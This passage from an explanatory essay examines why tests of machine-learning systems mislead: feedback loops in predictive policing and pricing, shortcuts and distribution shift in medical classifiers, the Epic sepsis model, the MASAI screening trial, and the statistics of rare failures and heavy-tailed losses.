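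The main practical difficulty is that a developer usually does not know ε. Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining on real credit data, but had to assume how applicants would change their behaviour in response. Their theory identifies ε as the quantity to measure, but does not provide a way to estimate it from past records.

### Patrols that produce their own records

Some police forces send patrols where software predicts crime will happen. Officers record the crimes they discover, and those records influence the next predictions. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this process with an urn containing red and black balls, one colour for each of two areas. Each day, the colour of a randomly drawn ball determines which area the only officer visits. The ball goes back into the urn, and if the officer discovers a crime, another ball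 of the same colour is added.

If the two areas have equal crime rates, the model never learns this, and the long-run split of patrols depends on the records each area had at the start and on early luck. If the officer discovers a crime on 10% of visits to one area and 11% of visits to the other, the second area's share of patrols eventually approaches 100%, although dividing patrols between the areas in proportion to their crime rates would give it 52%.

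Patrols can take a very long time to concentrate in one area. If both areas start with the same number of records and old records never expire, a rough calculation suggests that the second area's records would have to grow by a factor of about 30 billion before it got 90% of the patrols. The loop runs much faster when old records expire. In a simulation that used estimated rates of drug use in Oakland, California, each record had a 1% chance of disappearing after every round. Within 1,000 days, nearly all patrols were going to the area with the most past incidents. Its share should have been 57% in one comparison and 61% in another.

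Ensign and colleagues also simulated PredPol, a commercial program that several US cities have used. They ran 300 simulations, each covering a year, with the same underlying crime rates. The way the program divided patrols varied so widely between runs that the result of one could not be used to predict the next.

Residents' crime reports weaken the loop because they do not depend on where police patrol. If reports and patrol discoveries count equally, the formula in the paper gives the busiest Oakland area about 60% of patrols in the first comparison, close to the correct 57%. This assumes that residents' reports reflect the true crime rate in every area. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier simulation of Bogotá in which districts that reported a smaller share of their crimes got fewer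 predicted hot spots, whatever their actual crime rate.

Developers can correct the records if they know how the system produced them. Suppose patrols go to one area 90% of the time and to the other 10% of the time. Ensign and colleagues would discard 90% of the crimes that patrols discover in the first area and 10% of those in the second. The chance that a patrol visits an area and the system keeps what it finds is then 9% in both, so the remaining records reflect the crime rates. In the PredPol simulations, this made the predictions fluctuate around the correct values.

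There is little field evidence for this feedback loop. A randomised trial in Los Angeles compared days when human analysts chose the patrol areas with days when an algorithm did. It found no significant racial difference in arrests but, as Semsar and colleagues point out, it did not examine where patrols would concentrate after long use. In their own 300-day simulation of Baltimore, predictive software was fairer and more accurate on average than ordinary hot-spot policing, which also sends officers where past records are concentrated, but the software's bias grew faster. In some versions of the simulation, the extra patrols went to White neighbourhoods, the opposite of what earlier work on Oakland had found.

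The urn model also leaves out deterrence. If patrols prevent crime, a heavily patrolled area may produce fewer records over time, which would send patrols elsewhere. The simulations are good evidence that the loop can happen, but they do not show how strong it has been in any real city.

### Loops that correct errors, and experiments that measure them

Feedback does not always make errors worse. Zillow, an American property website, publishes value estimates for about 104 million homes. Sellers use the estimates to set prices, and Zillow uses those prices to update its estimates. Fu, Jin and Liu (2023) measured this loop in three cities in *Does Human-algorithm Feedback Loop Lead To Error Propagation?* They used sudden updates to Zillow's algorithm to separate the effect of an estimate from the qualities of the house. When the estimate was 1% higher, the seller's asking price was 0.733% higher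 on average.

Because that response is below 1, errors shrink. If Zillow's next estimate copied the asking price, a one-off error of 10% would fall to 7.3%, then 5.4%, then 3.9%. In practice Zillow averages the prices of similar homes, so errors in opposite directions also cancel out. Fu and colleagues checked this against the market disturbances that followed when the US declared a Covid emergency in March 2020, and found that the disturbances faded within a few months.

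This is strong evidence that a real feedback loop can be harmless when disturbances are temporary. If the algorithm instead had a permanent flaw that added 1% to every estimate in each round, the error would build up to about 3.7% under the simplified rule. Averaging similar homes would not remove the error, because they would all share it.

The definition of an error also matters. The sleep campaign may have corrected an error by the video platform's usual measure, since the system seems to have learned more about what people wanted to watch. But learning this made the system worse at the job the campaign was for.

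Long experiments can measure many of these effects before a company commits to a system. The sleep-reminder study detected a rise that lasted two months, which a test on old data would have missed. Researchers can also run a feedback loop on a small scale. In *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2026), D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues asked hundreds of people to choose news articles from lists that changed as earlier participants clicked. In one version, "highlighting" an article raised its rank much more than clicking on it, and the lists depended mainly on the choices of people with similar politics. Participants in that version chose more extreme and polarised articles than participants who shared a single list ranked only by clicks. People with extreme views highlighted more often, which moved the articles they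 preferred up the list for moderates on the same side. The experiment did not measure whether participants' opinions changed.

But a platform's experiment may underestimate a loop if both groups use the same model. In the sleep-reminder study, data from users eligible for the bonus could have influenced everyone's recommendations, which would have narrowed the difference between the groups. Luo and colleagues therefore treat their estimates as lower bounds.

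Loops with a response close to 1 also take the longest to measure. In the viewing example, the prediction gets within 10% of its final value after three rounds of retraining if ε is 0.5, but needs 21 rounds if ε is 0.9. With weekly retraining and an ε of 0.9, a nine-week experiment would end with a prediction of about 65 minutes, short of the eventual 100.

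## Why medical classifiers can fail outside the conditions they were tested in

A classifier's label on a chest X-ray doesn't change whether the patient has pneumonia, so medical image classifiers mostly don't have the feedback loops that make feed rankers hard to test. Developers can test a classifier on thousands of old scans that already have a diagnosis. But a high score is evidence only about similar scans, and another hospital's scans may be different.

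### How developers score a classifier

Developers usually split their scans into three sets. They train the model on the largest, use a small one to decide when to stop training, and keep the third for a final test. The trained model gives each new scan a score and flags the scan if the score is above a chosen threshold.

Sensitivity is the share of ill patients for whom the classifier raises an alarm, and specificity is the share of healthy patients for whom it doesn't. A doctor who has just received an alarm wants to know the positive predictive value, which is the share of alarms that are correct.

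Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity but usually reduces specificity. Researchers often report the AUC (area under the curve) to compare models without choosing a threshold. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen ill patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Positive predictive value also depends on prevalence, the share of patients who are ill:

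**positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]**

Suppose a classifier has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and 1,000 patients go through it at each of two clinics:

| | 10% of patients ill | 1% of patients ill |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients | 100 | 10 |
| Correct alarms | 90 | 9 |
| False alarms | 90 | 99 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 50% | 8.3% |

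The classifier is equally good at both clinics, but half of its alarms are correct at the first and only one in twelve at the second. Staff at the second may reasonably start to ignore it.

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34% of the scans had a pneumonia label. They tested it on new scans from that hospital and on scans of outpatients in Indiana, where the prevalence was 1%, setting the threshold in both places to catch at least 95% of cases. At Mount Sinai, 48% of its alarms were right, compared with only about 1% in Indiana. The lower prevalence explains most of the drop. Specificity, the share of scans without pneumonia that the network correctly cleared, also fell from 43% to 9%, but even if it had stayed at 43%,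 only about 1.7% of the Indiana alarms would have been right.

A hospital can correct for prevalence if it knows how common the disease is among its own patients. The loss of specificity is harder to predict because it depends on which features the network has learned to use.

### Chest X-rays that gave away the hospital

A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the correct label in the developer's data without being a sign of the disease. Zech and colleagues found one when they trained a network on scans from Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. Only 1.2% of the NIH scans had a pneumonia label. The network's AUC was 0.931 on new scans from the two hospitals mixed together, but 0.805 on the Mount Sinai scans alone and 0.733 on the NIH scans alone.

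The score was higher on the mixture than on either hospital's scans alone because most of the ill patients came from Mount Sinai and most of the healthy ones from the NIH. In nearly three-quarters of random pairs of one ill and one healthy patient from the mixture, the ill patient is from Mount Sinai and the healthy one from the NIH. A program that used only the source of each scan would rank all those pairs correctly. Zech and colleagues calculated that such a program would have an AUC of 0.861, even though it ignores the lungs.

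A network that the researchers trained to identify which hospital a scan came from was right for more than 99.9% of scans from the two hospitals. One clue was the small metal marker that technicians place on the patient to distinguish left from right, which looks different at different hospitals. But the network could also identify the hospital without it. When the researchers divided NIH scans into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% confidence.

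To check that the network exploited these clues, the researchers built artificial training sets in which 5% of all patients had pneumonia but the split between the hospitals varied. They then tested each network on new scans from the same two hospitals and on the scans from Indiana:

| Pneumonia in the training data | AUC at the same hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% at both hospitals | 0.739 | 0.732 |
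| 9% at Mount Sinai, 1% at the NIH | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% at Mount Sinai, 0.1% at the NIH | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The better the network did on the developer's test, the worse it did elsewhere. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 scans there had a pneumonia label, and the last figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.55 to 0.73. But the gap between the two tests was too large to be due to chance in every unbalanced version, including two in which the NIH had more pneumonia.

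Using data from a single hospital would not solve the problem. Another network correctly identified whether a portable X-ray came from Mount Sinai's wards or its emergency department on all of more than 6,000 test scans. The departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were stored with black and white reversed, which the researchers noticed only when they looked through the images by hand. Pneumonia was more common on the wards, so a network trained to detect it could also have used these differences as a shortcut.

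A classifier can rely on a shortcut that works on old scans from any hospital in the world. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so a network trained to detect collapsed lungs can learn to recognise the tube instead. It would pass a test on those scans but fail in an emergency department, where patients arrive without a tube.

In these older experiments, the researchers used a network design from the 2010s and shrank each scan to 224 by 224 pixels, which removes detail that radiologists use. Newer models learn from more scans and can also learn from written reports, but they still pick up information that has no direct connection with disease. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025), Yang and colleagues found that one such chest X-ray model encoded a lot of information about patients' age, sex and race. It was more likely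 than radiologists to miss disease in marginalised groups, such as Black women. This suggests that newer models can still use shortcuts, but doesn't prove that shortcuts caused the missed diagnoses.

### New scanners, new patients and new habits

A shortcut does no damage as long as it works. It stops working when there is a distribution shift, meaning that the cases a system is used on differ from those it was trained or tested on.

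A new scanner may produce images with different contrast, sharpness or compression. A radiologist adjusts without much thought, but a network trained only on images from one manufacturer's scanners may have learned patterns that depend on those scanners.

Patients can also differ in how sick they are. Most of the Mount Sinai scans came from portable machines, which staff use for patients too ill to go to the radiology department. If those patients have more advanced pneumonia, it is probably easier to see, so a network's sensitivity could be lower for outpatients with early disease. Correcting for prevalence would not fix this, because the formula uses fixed values for sensitivity and specificity.

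Medical practice can also differ between testing and use. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe a skin-cancer classifier that relied heavily on the ink doctors had drawn around spots they found suspicious. If a clinic used the classifier before a doctor had examined the patient, that ink would be missing. Hospitals can also define a disease differently. Mount Sinai's labels marked a scan as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than the other hospitals used, so some apparent mistakes could come from different definitions of pneumonia.

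A change in conditions does not always make results worse. Zech and colleagues point out that a model trained on messy data can do better on cleaner data from elsewhere. In their experiments, networks trained at one of two hospitals did clearly worse at the other, but showed no clear drop in Indiana. They also cite an eye-disease study in which agreement with human experts ranged from 66% to 91% across outside hospitals, so a developer who tested at only one of them could have reported either figure.

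### Ten models with the same test score

D'Amour and colleagues found that identically trained models can fail differently, so developers cannot predict the failures that shortcuts and shifts will cause in the other models by studying how one of them failed.

A training process is underspecified if it can produce many models that score equally well in testing but behave differently in use. The equation x + y = 10 is similarly underspecified, because x and y could both be 5, or x could be 1 and y could be 9, and nothing in the equation favours either solution. A neural network has millions of weights, and many combinations of them fit the training data about equally well. The random numbers that the program uses to start training partly determine which combination the developer gets.

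The effect is easiest to see with ordinary photographs. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 networks that differed only in those random numbers. Their accuracy on the standard test averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, so they looked interchangeable. When the researchers pixelated the photographs, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A network's rank on the standard test was a poor predictor of its rank on the pixelated photographs.

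The medical experiments used designs that Google had developed for real clinics. In the first, the researchers trained ten models to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, then tested the models on a type of camera absent from the training data. The models' AUCs varied more on the new camera than on the standard test, and the difference was unlikely to be due to chance, even with only 287 images from the new camera. Two of the models gave similarly reliable probabilities for all four familiar cameras, but their reliability differed considerably on the new one.

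They also trained ten models to recognise skin conditions and compared their accuracy on different skin types, but the evidence here is weaker. Accuracy varied more between models on two of the skin types than it did overall. For one of these, the small number of images could explain the difference. For the other, a darker skin type with 798 images, this much variation would occur by chance about 3% of the time. The researchers checked four skin types and described the result as exploratory.

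Because of underspecification, a company could retrain its eye model on the same data, get the same test score and ship an update that behaves differently on one clinic's camera. Such differences between models, which could protect job applicants, are a drawback for a hospital because its checks on one version may not apply to the next.

Developers can reduce the uncertainty with stress tests, which measure performance separately for each camera, skin type or other condition that might affect it. These tests cover only the conditions that someone thought to include.

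### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known failure of a widely used medical classifier involved a model that predicts sepsis from patient records. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and about a third of patients who die in US hospitals have it. Early treatment saves lives, but the first symptoms are vague. Epic Systems, whose record-keeping software is used in more than half of US hospitals, released the model in 2018 to estimate each patient's risk of sepsis about every 15 minutes. Epic had developed it using data from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

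The first prominent outside test came three years later. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) examined 38,455 stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospitals between December 2018 and October 2019. It compared the model's scores with a definition of sepsis based on federal criteria. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, and the model raised no alarm in 1,709 of those, or 67%.

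Epic's sepsis model raised alarms in 6,971 hospital stays, but only about 12% of those patients had sepsis. Its AUC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The model identified 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or about one for every 38 patients it flagged.

Epic disputed the findings. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the company said the researchers had tested a hypothetical set-up without the tuning that hospitals should do first. Epic argued that the alarm threshold of six was low and suited a team that wanted to check many patients, and that a higher threshold would suit ordinary doctors and nurses because it would cause fewer false alarms. The company also pointed to the 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed.

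The 183 patients count in the model's favour because finding that many people in under a year at one health system could save lives if staff acted on the alarms. The argument about the threshold is weaker. Six was within Epic's recommended range of five to eight, and Michigan's committee had chosen it for the hospital's alerts. Raising the threshold would also have made the model miss more than two-thirds of cases. Changing the threshold cannot raise the AUC, which measures how well the model ranks patients.

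### Whether the model or the data was at fault

Santoro (2026), in *When AI Fails, What Actually Failed?*, argues that the model was not to blame, because Michigan's records were incomplete and inconsistently coded, and a doctor relying on them would have been misled too.

Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers behind the 2021 study, attributed the problem to how Epic had developed the model. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified past sepsis cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently. It also dated the start of sepsis from when a clinician acted, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict when doctors would recognise sepsis rather than when patients would develop it. Singh added that Epic's analysis was not wrong by its own definition. The health-care algorithm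 that used cost in place of need was similarly accurate about the wrong quantity.

A later study supports Singh's explanation. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, scored the model on 77,582 Michigan hospital stays, 4.9% of which involved sepsis. They varied which predictions counted:

| Predictions included | AUC | Sensitivity | Share of alarms that were right |
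|---|---|---|---|
| Whole hospital stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before any sign that staff were testing for or treating sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The sepsis model looked accurate only after doctors had begun to act. Before then, an alarm was right about 5% of the time, no better than picking patients at random. Researchers call this label leakage, meaning that the inputs contain traces of the answer. An order for antibiotics or a blood test shows that a doctor already suspects an infection, much as a chest tube shows that someone has found a collapsed lung. Jenna Wiens, who worked on the study, said in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) that the team suspected the records reflected clinicians' own suspicions, perhaps unintentionally.

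Some of the drop was inevitable, because a patient's record contains less information early in a stay. Missing data could be part of the explanation, as Santoro argues. But the model reached an AUC of 0.87 on the same records once they included the doctors' own decisions, so it was not simply unable to process them.

The introduction to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that AUCs ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 in studies of the original model at other hospitals, partly because researchers counted different predictions. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with higher-risk patients, where more people had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses.

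### The second version

Epic released a redesigned model in 2022 that used a newer clinical definition of sepsis and let each hospital adjust the model using its own past records. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026). The new model ran live, while the old one scored the same patients in the background.

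The new model's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across the four systems, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. When the researchers counted only predictions made before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis, the new model's AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90. Both models scored the same patients, so poor records cannot explain the gap between them, and much of the original failure must have been in the old model. But hospitals had adjusted only the new model to their own records, so part of the gain could come from learning local coding habits, which would give Santoro's explanation some support.

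The new model still produced many false alarms. When the threshold at each health system was set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of alarms were correct. These thresholds ranged from 14 to 37, so a score of 30 would trigger an alarm at one health system but not at another. The share of correct alarms also depended on how common sepsis was. The model ranked patients best at MetroHealth in Cleveland, with an AUC of 0.92, but only 20% of its alarms there were correct. At Oregon Health & Science University, the AUC was 0.85, but 26% of alarms were correct because sepsis was more than three times as common.

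These results may overstate the model's accuracy, because the definition of sepsis counted only patients who eventually received cultures and antibiotics. If the model and the staff both missed a patient with sepsis who was never treated, the study would count the model's decision as correct. An alarm could also prompt a doctor to order the tests that then helped confirm it. Wong and colleagues consider this a limited problem, since sepsis rates did not change after the new model was introduced. The study did not measure whether the model saved lives.

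In August 2025, Epic said that 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals between them, were using the new model. More than 100 organisations were still using the old one.

### When clinicians rely on the software

If a classifier misses an illness, staff can still treat the patient if they notice it. In 85% of the sepsis cases in Kamran's data, staff had begun tests or treatment before the patient met the formal criteria. The damage from a classifier's mistakes therefore depends on how people respond to it. Too many false alarms can lead staff to dismiss the correct ones, which hospitals call alert fatigue. Automation bias is the opposite problem, a tendency to accept a computer's answer even when other evidence contradicts it.

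Dratsch and colleagues measured this bias in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). They asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists classified about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. The effect might be smaller in a real clinic, where mistakes have consequences and staff can learn how often the software is wrong.

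Relying on software may also change how well doctors work without it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres started using AI to spot growths. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of these procedures in the three months before AI was introduced and in 22.4% in the three months after. The doctors may have become less attentive or lost some skill, but the researchers did not assign patients or procedures at random, so differences in the patients or the workload could also explain the drop.

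Automation bias weakens the protection a human check is supposed to provide. Suppose a classifier and a radiologist each miss 10% of tumours. If their errors are independent, they will both miss 1% of tumours. If the radiologist accepts half of the software's all-clears without looking at the scan, the figure rises to 5.5%. Testing the software or the radiologist alone can't measure this increase.

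### A randomised trial in Swedish breast screening

The strongest evidence for medical classifiers comes from the Mammography Screening with AI (MASAI) trial, which tested the software and radiologists together in Sweden's national screening programme. Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women either to AI-supported screening or to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results.

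The software gave each mammogram in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10 and highlighted suspicious areas. A radiologist still read every mammogram, and a second radiologist read those with a score of 10. This arrangement cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings after the last one found nothing. Some are tumours that radiologists overlooked, and others grew quickly after the screening. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) gives rates of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The trial's conclusion was that AI-supported screening was "non-inferior", meaning it was not worse than standard screening by more than a margin set in advance.

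AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* makes a stronger claim than the data support. The rates do differ by 12%, but that is a difference between about 82 cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other, which chance could easily produce. The AI group also had fewer interval cancers that were large or of more aggressive types.

The evidence for better detection is stronger. Epocrates' *AI-assisted mammography matches standard double reading in major screening* reports a sensitivity of 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. Chance alone would produce a difference this large about three times in a hundred. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so the extra detection did not bring more false alarms.

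How much this benefits women is still uncertain. The published rates imply that AI-supported screening found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Some of the additional tumours would probably have been found at the next screening, when they might have been harder to treat. Others may have been growing so slowly that they would never have caused harm. Longer follow-up would help to distinguish these possibilities.

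Even with that uncertainty, MASAI is much better evidence than an accuracy test on old scans. The women were ordinary participants in a screening programme, and the results include the effects of any automation bias among the radiologists and any cancers missed because of shortcuts in the software. The trial shows that a medical classifier can work outside the laboratory. It also shows that a hospital can substantially reduce its radiologists' work without losing accuracy, at least when the software is mainly used to choose which scans get a second reader.

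### When the software, equipment or population changes

Results from a trial like MASAI can predict what will happen to similar women if the programme keeps the same software, similar mammography machines and the same way of working. Few programmes will keep all of these for long. The trial enrolled women in 2021 and 2022, but interval cancers take time to develop, so the final results did not appear until January 2026. A vendor can release several new versions of its software in that time.

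A new version of the software may well be better, but D'Amour's experiments suggest that an equal or higher score on the vendor's test does not guarantee the same behaviour on every machine. Changing the mammography machine but keeping the old software could have a similar effect. If the new machine's images led to slightly lower risk scores, fewer women would get a score of 10, and some who needed a second reader would not have one. The total number of alarms might barely change, so nobody would notice the problem quickly.

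In a different population, the share of alarms that are correct would change even if sensitivity and specificity stayed the same. In MASAI, about 8 in every 1,000 women in the AI group had a cancer that was found at screening or appeared before the next screening, which implies that about 30% of alarms were correct. In a group with half as much cancer, such as younger women, the figure would be about 18%. Sensitivity could also fall, because younger women tend to have denser breasts, which make tumours harder to see.

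The comparison also depends on how many radiologists in a country currently read each mammogram. In the United States, usually only one does, so the software would not save a second reading. American hospitals cannot learn from the trial how much AI support would help their radiologists or whether it would make them less careful. A trial of 100,000 women is also too small to rule out rare failures.

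Repeating the whole MASAI trial after each software update would be impractical. A screening programme could instead run the new version on stored mammograms and check within days whether it gives high scores to the women who turned out to have cancer. This would detect many software faults, but it wouldn't test how radiologists respond to the scores, which was part of what MASAI measured.

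## Why testing says little about rare and very large failures

About 53,000 women in the MASAI trial had AI-supported screening. If the software had a fault that endangered one woman in a million, the trial had only about a 5% chance of including one such case. Most tests of narrow systems are smaller.

To forecast the harm from rare failures, a developer needs to know how often the system fails and how much damage a failure does. The failure rate is hard to measure because a rare failure may not occur in any test of practical length. The amount of damage can stay unknown even after many failures, because a few huge losses may account for much of the total and the record may contain none of them.

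### What a test without failures can show

Suppose a developer tests a system on n independent cases and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

**(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05**

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

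**p ≈ 3/n**

Under the rule of three, if a system completes n trials without a failure, a developer can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/n. After 300 such trials, that limit is 1 in 100. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million takes about 3 million trials without a failure, or about 4.7 million trials if one of them fails.

Small tests can hardly distinguish a good system from a much worse one when both rarely fail. A test of 10,000 cases would find no failures 99% of the time in a system that fails once in a million cases, and 90% of the time in one that fails ten times as often.

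Even a failure rate of one in a million may be too high. A system that makes a billion decisions a day would fail 1,000 times a day at that rate. To show that it fails less than once a day, its developer would need 3 billion trials without a failure. The system would make that many decisions in its first three days of use, so its owner could learn the failure rate quickly if someone could tell which decisions were wrong. For the Arkansas care algorithm and the British visa tests, identifying the wrong decisions took years.

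The rule of three also assumes that the test cases resemble those the system will meet in use, which may not hold under distribution shift, and that the trials are independent. Test cases that are similar to each other provide less evidence, as the variance formula for correlated errors implies. Suppose a developer tests a driving system on 3 million images taken from 3,000 short videos, with 1,000 nearly identical frames in each. If the system gets every frame of a video right or every frame wrong, the developer has only 3,000 independent trials. The upper bound on the failure rate is then one in a thousand instead of one in a million. If errors within a video are only partly correlated, the bound lies between the two.

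### A million years of testing

Engineers met this problem long before machine learning became common. Civil aviation often requires fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this requirement isn't excessive, since even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

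In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test software to an even stricter standard. If the chance of failure on a ten-hour flight is one in a billion, the average time to a failure is 10 billion hours, or about 1.14 million years. Testing ten copies at once would reduce this to about 114,000 years, and testing 10,000 copies would reduce it to about 114 years. Even then, testers would expect to see only one failure in that time, which would be too little data for a good estimate.

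Developers normally fix faults as they find them, so the software should improve during the test. Butler and Finelli examined whether these repairs would shorten testing. In one experiment, a program's chance of failing on each input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the required standard after 23 repairs, but finding the last fault alone would take about 340,000 years at ten inputs a second.

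Testing has diminishing returns because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and ruling that out by testing requires running the program again for a long time.

Another possible solution is to have three teams write the program separately and use whichever output most versions agree on. If each version fails once in a million runs and their failures are independent, two will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. At one run a second, that is about one system failure in 100 million hours. But if the versions fail on the same inputs, the chance of a system failure in any given hour could be as high as about 1%.

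Testing cannot establish the independence this calculation depends on. Butler and Finelli give the example of versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million hours. A 100-year test would have about a 92% chance of showing no joint failure. An engineer who took this as proof of independence would underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of more than 300. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 separately written versions of a program ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

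Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics, which combine earlier beliefs with new evidence. If an observer knows nothing about a program beforehand and sees it run for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another t hours is:

**t₀ / (t₀ + t)**

After a system has run for 1,000 hours without failure, there is an even chance that it will run for another 1,000 without failure, but only a 9% chance that it will run for another 10,000. An observer would have to watch it run for a billion hours without failure before there was an even chance of another billion.

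Software can still be very reliable. Littlewood and Strigini mention telephone switches in the United States that reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year. The evidence came from years of use in many copies, and even that record did not rule out a large failure. On 15 January 1990, a fault in a software update disrupted AT&T's long-distance network for about nine hours, as recovering switches sent messages that made neighbouring switches reset too.

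*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, recommends statistical testing but recognises that such testing can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

The argument is weaker for systems that developers can test much faster than people use them. Butler and Finelli calculate that a program which handles one input a day, and takes a tenth of a second to test on each, could meet their standard after about 1.3 years of testing. A medical image classifier is closer to this program than to an aircraft's controls. At a tenth of a second per scan, it could process 3 million stored scans in under four days, but it is difficult to find that many varied scans with known correct answers. Stored records are less useful for testing trading programs and feed rankers, because these systems' outputs affect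 the inputs they later receive.

### When a few losses make up much of the total

Even if a developer knew exactly how often a system would fail, they would still need to know the average damage per failure to calculate the expected loss. That average is easy to estimate only if the damage doesn't vary too much. For example, a sample of adults that happens to miss the tallest one in a thousand still gives a good average height, because those people account for barely more than a thousandth of everyone's combined height.

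Losses are heavy-tailed if a few very large ones make up much of the total. A common model is the Pareto distribution, in which the probability of a loss larger than x is:

**P(loss > x) = (m / x)ᵅ**

Here m is the smallest loss that counts, and α (alpha) determines how quickly losses become rarer as they get larger. A lower α means a heavier tail. If m is $10,000 and α is 1.2, half of all incidents cost less than about $18,000, but the average is $60,000. One incident in a thousand costs more than $3.2 million, and the average among those is about $19 million.

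The share of the expected loss that comes from the worst fraction q of incidents is:

**share = q^(1 − 1/α)**

With an α of 1.2, the exponent is one sixth, so the worst 0.1% of incidents account for about 32% of the expected loss. A record of 100 incidents has about a 90% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰) of containing none of these. Records without any of them would show an average loss of about $41,000, which is roughly a third too low. By the rule of three, a record must contain about 3,000 incidents to have a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

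More data improve the estimated average only slowly. For most quantities, halving the typical error in the average takes four times as many observations. With an α of 1.2, it takes about 64 times as many, because a single new incident can outweigh all the earlier ones.

The results also depend heavily on α:

| α | Average loss | Share from the worst 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | $110,000 | 53% |
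| 1.2 | $60,000 | 32% |
| 1.5 | $30,000 | 10% |
| 2 | $20,000 | 3% |

If the true Pareto exponent is 1.2, an estimate from 100 incidents would typically have a 95% interval from about 0.96 to 1.44. At the upper end, the worst one in a thousand incidents would account for 12% of the expected loss. Below 1, the distribution has no finite average. A company could therefore have records of 100 incidents, know that the losses followed a Pareto distribution, and still be unable to say what the expected loss from the next incident would be.

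### What banks' losses look like

Banks keep some of the best records for checking whether real losses have this shape. Their "operational losses" are those caused by fraud, mistakes and broken systems rather than by bad loans or investments. In a 2004 paper, Marco Moscadelli of the Bank of Italy analysed about 47,000 operational losses from 89 banks, collected by the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards. He fitted a curve to the largest losses in each of eight lines of business. The value equivalent to α was below 1 in six of them and between 1 and 1.2 in the other two.

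The 1.2 in the example is moderate compared with these figures. But a bank can't lose an infinite amount, so a curve without a finite average must stop being accurate somewhere beyond the data. Combining data from small and large banks could also have made the tail look heavier than it is for any one of them. There is strong evidence that operational losses are heavy-tailed, but the exact exponents are much less certain.

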